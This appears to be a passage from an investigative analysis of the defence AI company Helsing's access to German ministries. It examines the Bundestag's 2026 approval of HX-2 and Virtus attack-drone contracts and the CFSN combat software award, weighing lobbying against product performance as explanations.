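| 24 June 2024 | Philipp and Parliamentary State Secretary Franziska Brantner (economics) | Video call on AI and its military use |
| 16 August 2024 | Philipp | Security and defence industry |
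| 5 December 2024 | Economics Minister Robert Habeck and Pistorius | Industry round table |
| 17 February 2025 | Zimmer | "General exchange" with Helsing alone |
| 27 March 2025 | Pistorius, Finance Minister Jörg Kukies and two state secretaries | Round table with start-ups, investors and arms firms |

The undated meeting is the most interesting because it probably took place in the months before the ministry chose Saab and Helsing to equip its Eurofighters in 2023. Zimmer's list appears to run in date order, and this entry falls between the Berlin air show of June 2022 and the Munich Security Conference of February 2023. The meeting is not improper in itself, since a ministry has to speak to possible suppliers. It would look worse if competitors had been given no meetings, but the list also contains many talks with Airbus, Hensoldt and other electronics firms.

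Helsing's access in 2024 was good for a company of its age but ordinary for the arms industry. Philipp's list for that year includes three separate meetings with Helsing, four each with Rheinmetall, Airbus and Hensoldt, two with the drone maker Quantum Systems and eleven with the shipbuilder Lürssen. His first recorded meeting with Scherf was one of a series of meetings with seven arms companies in five weeks. Habeck met Rheinmetall's chief executive individually at least three times between 2022 and 2024, but the government lists no individual meeting between him and Scherf.

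The round tables suggest that Helsing's standing rose quickly. In June 2024 it was the only young company named alongside Airbus, Diehl, Hensoldt and other established manufacturers. By March 2025 many start-ups were also taking part, including its drone rival Stark. General Catalyst, one of Helsing's investors, was there too.

These lists are far from complete. The government says it has no duty to record every conversation, keeps no minutes, and may have missed some contacts. In its answer to the AfD, the defence ministry gave "general exchange" as the subject of nearly every meeting, including Helsing's on 17 February 2025, four days after the company announced its second Ukrainian drone order.

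The lists also concentrate on ministers and state secretaries, and largely leave out the heads of department and the staff of the procurement office, BAAINBw, who write requirements and compare bids. None of the three questions covered the finance ministry under Lindner. Members of the Bundestag do not have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, although those on the budget committee vote on every large purchase. Such contacts usually become public only through journalists. The Left's question cites one case, a €24,000 event at which the American arms maker Lockheed Martin promoted its F-35 fighter to members inside the Bundestag.

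### Moves from the ministry to arms companies

Job notices filed with the defence ministry are evidence against the idea that Helsing grew by hiring from the ministry. Former soldiers and some former officials must report a planned job if it relates to their old duties and could harm the service's interests. Between January 2018 and August 2023, the ministry received 330 such notices for jobs at arms companies. Airbus companies accounted for 52 and Rheinmetall companies for 35. Helsing does not appear in the list, which includes companies with a single notice.

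The count is useful but limited. Helsing existed for less than half of the period it covers. Salaried staff without civil-servant status do not have to report new jobs, and for those who do, the duty ends after five years at most. Scherf's career change would not be counted as a move to an arms company because he returned to McKinsey before joining Helsing.

A later count, covering October 2021 to December 2024, is less informative because the ministry named only employers with at least five notices. Those employers account for 312 of the 411 notices it received. Helsing could account for up to four of the remaining 99, which involve unnamed companies.

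Britain has handled a comparable case more openly. James Heappey, a former armed forces minister, took a paid role as senior adviser to Helsing's British company. ACOBA, the committee that then advised on former ministers' jobs, published its advice in *Advice Letter James Heappey Senior Advisor Helsing Limited* (2025). The letter names Heappey, his old post, his new employer and the role, and covers the risks arising from his decisions in office, so anyone can judge the case. ACOBA could not forbid a job, and the government closed the committee in October 2025.

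Former German ministers and parliamentary state secretaries must report any job they plan to take within 18 months of leaving office. The government can impose a waiting period and has to publish its decision. For soldiers and officials, the government releases only totals, citing data protection, so the public cannot check whether someone who worked on a Helsing purchase later joined the company.

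## What German contracts show about Helsing's influence

Helsing's contacts in Berlin matter mainly if they affected what Germany bought. Two projects in 2026 offer a way to check this: a purchase of attack drones and the development of software for combat aircraft. The drone purchase is much better documented.

### How Germany makes a large arms purchase

A purchase starts when the armed forces describe a military gap, such as targets their artillery cannot reach. The defence ministry turns this into requirements such as range and delivery date. BAAINBw, the procurement office, looks for products that meet the requirements, tests them and negotiates a contract. Above the €25 million threshold, the finance ministry submits the contract to the budget committee, which can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. The defence committee also discusses these submissions, as the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung*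 (2026) for its meeting of 8 July shows, but the budget committee releases the money.

Lobbying is probably most valuable at the first step, when the army decides what it needs. If it decides that it needs a drone with a range of 100 kilometres, makers of shorter-range drones are excluded before the first trial. During the trials the product matters more, though a company can still argue about what a failed flight means. By the time the budget committee sees a contract, BAAINBw has chosen the supplier and agreed the terms.

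The committee also has little time for each case. The defence ministry (BMVg) sent it more than 100 such submissions in 2025, a record. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026), the budget committee's agenda for 25 February 2026, lists six military contracts above the threshold. The same five members, one from each parliamentary group, are the rapporteurs for all six and study the papers on behalf of their colleagues. A lobbyist can therefore reach the members who know most about a weapons purchase by contacting five people.

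### The drone trials and the reports from Ukraine

Germany's planners started small, with a budget of €150 million for an initial capability and an operational area of 100 by 100 kilometres, according to Calibre Defence. The advertised ranges of Helsing's HX-2 and its main rival, the Virtus from the Berlin start-up Stark, both fit that area well, so the requirement does not look tailored to Helsing.

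The ministry wanted the drones quickly. Wiegold (2026) explains in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* that German law treats loitering munitions as ammunition, so they need no certification as aircraft. The ministry also chose to buy, test and train at the same time. It made further development part of its agreement with the manufacturers, although a product that still needs development after delivery would normally count as a procurement failure.

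Helsing did well in the German trials of October 2025. According to DroneXL (2026), all 17 test flights of Helsing's HX-2 succeeded, while Stark's Virtus missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, could not produce a working demonstrator. The Jerusalem Post calls the Stark trials live-fire, but the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, quoted by Pflueger in an article for IMI (2026), reported that the drones in the German tests carried no live munitions.

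The HX-2's record in Ukraine was worse. On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the drone had struggled to take off in tests with a Ukrainian regiment, that jamming near the front had cut its link to its operators, and that some of its promised AI components were missing. Nine days later *Welt* published figures from one Ukrainian unit showing that about 40% of missions ended in a hit or near miss. Nearly a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or were lost in flight to jamming or defects, and about 15% were shot down or failed because of faulty target tracking. That leaves about a quarter unexplained. A Ukrainian document listed dozens of other faults, including a broken rudder.

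Helsing rejected the criticism. It said that the officially documented hit rate of the first flights was encouraging, that it was too early to draw conclusions from the front, and that it expected the test results to carry over to combat, even under jamming. It also denied a separate claim, which DroneXL attributes to a briefing from Kyiv, that Russian jamming had reduced the hit rate to 36%.

Both sides could be largely right. A German test range does not reproduce Russian jamming, and *Defense Express*, a Ukrainian magazine, suggested that a drone could pass trials abroad and then struggle at the front because conditions there change so quickly. Many cheap drones in Ukraine also miss more often than they hit. But the HX-2 is not cheap, and its main selling point is that it keeps working when the radio link fails.

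The German military knew about these problems before the press did. Bloomberg based its report partly on a Bundeswehr presentation dated 20 November 2025. The ministry went ahead anyway, and Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reported on 21 January that the defence rapporteurs saw no risk to the purchase. Lobbying might explain this calm, but so might the ministry's plan, which was based from the start on the drones being unfinished.

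### The vote of 25 February

The ministry asked the committee to approve a framework contract with each company, meaning a first order with options for more. The sums became public through procurement papers that the *Financial Times* obtained. According to Resilience Media, the number of drones was blacked out in the papers, and nobody has explained why Stark's options were worth so much more than Helsing's.

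The committee approved first orders totalling about €536 million but sharply cut the ceilings. Seven weeks later it approved a third framework, probably for Rheinmetall (Defensemirror.com, *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*, 2026).

| Company and drone | First order | Ceiling proposed | Ceiling approved | Live-warhead tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
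| Helsing, HX-2 | €269 million | €1.46 billion | €1 billion | Passed in November 2026 |
| Stark, Virtus | €269 million | €2.86 billion | €1 billion | Passed in August 2026 |
| Rheinmetall, FV-014 | Almost €300 million | Almost €2.4 billion | Almost €2.4 billion (reported) | Still to come |

The cap took about a third off Helsing's potential contract and almost two thirds off Stark's. Members wrote that without parliamentary control there was a risk of "billions in de facto budget commitments". The defence ministry must now report to the committee before any further purchase, according to Prus in *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) explains that orders that would take either company past €1 billion need a new vote. Even so, Andreas Schwarz,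 the Social Democrats' rapporteur, told AFP that the programme would cost about €9 billion over several years, as reported in *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026).

Before the vote, politicians argued mostly about Peter Thiel, the American billionaire who owns part of Stark. Thiel is close to Donald Trump and has made comments hostile to liberal democracy, which worried politicians who wanted Germany to depend less on Washington. Sebastian Schäfer, the Greens' rapporteur, suggested that Stark find another investor. Stark replied that Thiel held less than 10% and had no special rights, and Defence Minister Boris Pistorius accepted its written assurance. The Christian Democrats had been less concerned than the ministry, according to Table.Media's *Combat drone procurement* (2026).

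Helsing's best-known investor, Daniel Ek, has no political profile comparable to Thiel's, so the debate over Stark's ownership did not extend to Helsing. The comparison with Thiel suited Helsing, which advertises its loyalty to democracies. It also led politicians to spend more time in the weeks before the vote discussing who owned Stark than whether Helsing's drone worked.

### Tests and deliveries since the vote

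Both drones have hit hard targets with live warheads at the Bundeswehr's test centre in Meppen. hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) dates Stark's success to late August and Helsing's to mid-November. This order is a little surprising after the 2025 trials, but it may only reflect the test schedule. BAAINBw says the overall qualification of both systems is still under way.

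Helsing has sold Germany fewer drones than the February headlines suggested. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reported first orders of 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones, which would work out at roughly €63,000 per HX-2 and €123,000 per Virtus, though the contracts may cover more than the drones themselves. But the 4,300 HX-2s are still only planned. The Bundestag allowed the purchase of series production drones only after a system qualifies, so the firm orders so far include only the munitions needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

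Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the military expects its first deliveries for training before the end of 2026. On 24 November the Bundeswehr announced in *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) that Germany's brigade in Lithuania had used loitering munitions in an exercise for the first time. The accompanying photograph shows a drone with X-shaped wings leaving a catapult, probably an HX-2, since the Virtus takes off vertically.

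### The combat software project

The second project came out of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a plan for a joint European fighter that collapsed in June 2026 after a long dispute between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault. Germany decided to continue alone with the software meant to let aircraft, drones and sensors share data, and called the national version the Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus (CFSN). *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reported on 29 June that Berlin was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing, citing documents that Politico had seen.

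Despite that headline, Helsing had not yet won the contract. The Bundestag's *2. Änderungs-/Ergänzungsmitteilung* (2026), a supplement dated 7 July, added CFSN stage 1 and 15 other military contracts above €25 million to the budget committee's agenda for 8 July. The CFSN entry lists no supplier or price, and an agenda does not record how members voted. Committee members may have had the papers for longer than a day, since Politico had seen documents in June, but 16 contracts are a lot to consider in one afternoon.

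Helsing handed over the source code of MissionOSBw on 4 November, which is strong but not conclusive evidence that the committee approved the contract and that Helsing and BAAINBw signed it. hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026) describes this software as the core of CFSN. Four months is a short time to write such software, so Helsing may have started earlier, at its own expense or under another contract.

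There is no clear evidence of a competition. EU rules let governments award some defence research and development without an open tender, and the committee's agenda lists CFSN as a development project, so a direct award could have been legal. Other companies could plausibly have bid. Airbus had led work on the equivalent software within FCAS, and by November Saab had presented its own AI agent for future combat aircraft. Helsing also had relevant experience. In 2023 it joined IBM's German subsidiary and another company in a contract to build AI infrastructure for FCAS.

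In its press release, *Softwarekern in staatlicher Hand* (2026), BAAINBw presents the code as a building block of digital sovereignty that is now in state hands, and Großwald calls the software state-owned. With the source code, the state's engineers can inspect the software and look for faults. If the licence allows, BAAINBw can also change the code or hire another company to do so, which would make Germany less dependent on Helsing. But Helsing will probably keep most of the work for some years, because the people who wrote a large program understand it best and this was only the first release.

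The handover also affects the pledge, because withholding updates has less effect on a customer that has the source code. An AfD-led government, which Reil worried about, would already have MissionOSBw. If the licence allows it, the German state could also pass the software to a foreign partner that Helsing would have refused.

### Testing influence against other explanations

Helsing did not get better terms than its rivals, as would be expected if it had unusual influence in Berlin. Stark received a first order of the same size and was offered a contract ceiling almost twice as high, despite missing its targets in the trials. Rheinmetall, which had no working demonstrator in 2025, was in line for a slightly larger first order by April 2026.

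Stark also had good contacts. It hired Johannes Arlt, a former deputy defence spokesman of the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, and Pflueger writes that Arlt is still often seen in the Bundestag. Lobbying by the whole industry may have helped persuade the ministry to buy attack drones at all, or to buy so many. However, the war in Ukraine gave the ministry continual reason to do so even without lobbying.

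The product and its timing explain more. The ministry wanted drones for the brigade in Lithuania by 2027, and Helsing had one that had passed its German trials and was already in use at the front. Helsing also offered delivery within 13 months, compared with up to 26 for Stark, according to DroneXL. But performance cannot explain why Helsing and Stark got first orders of the same size after such different trial results. The ministry seems to have wanted several German suppliers and to have accepted weak early results to get them.

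A shortage of European suppliers is the weakest explanation for the drone contracts. Germany found three domestic manufacturers in two months, and Poland's WB Group had been selling loitering munitions for years, though its best-known model has a much shorter range. Germany could also have bought from Israel, from which it already leases armed drones. The ministry seems to have preferred German companies, and all three benefited.

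These arguments are much less useful for CFSN, where no rival's offer is available for comparison. Helsing's earlier work on FCAS and the urgency after FCAS collapsed could explain the award, but good access to the ministry could too. Access would be harder to rule out if the contract were awarded without a competition.

BAAINBw's files could settle much of this. Dated drafts of the requirements and a record of who met the officials writing them would show whether a requirement changed in Helsing's favour after a meeting. BAAINBw's scoring of the bids would show whether Helsing won on criteria set in advance, and its market survey would show which other European companies it had considered. None of these records is public. Outsiders have only the committee's agendas, the leaked ceilings, the cap and short summaries of the tests.

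Rivals and auditors have added little evidence so far. Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, warned in September 2025 that military drones could become the defence industry's "biggest bubble", but he was complaining about the market, not favouritism. A losing bidder can bring documents to light by challenging an award before a procurement tribunal, but Rheinmetall has had less reason to do so since getting its own drone contract. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, does not appear to have published a report on either project, which is unsurprising so soon.

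The next large drone order should show more about Helsing's influence, because by then the ministry will have full qualification results for the HX-2 and the Virtus. It will have to explain to the committee why it wants more of one or the other.
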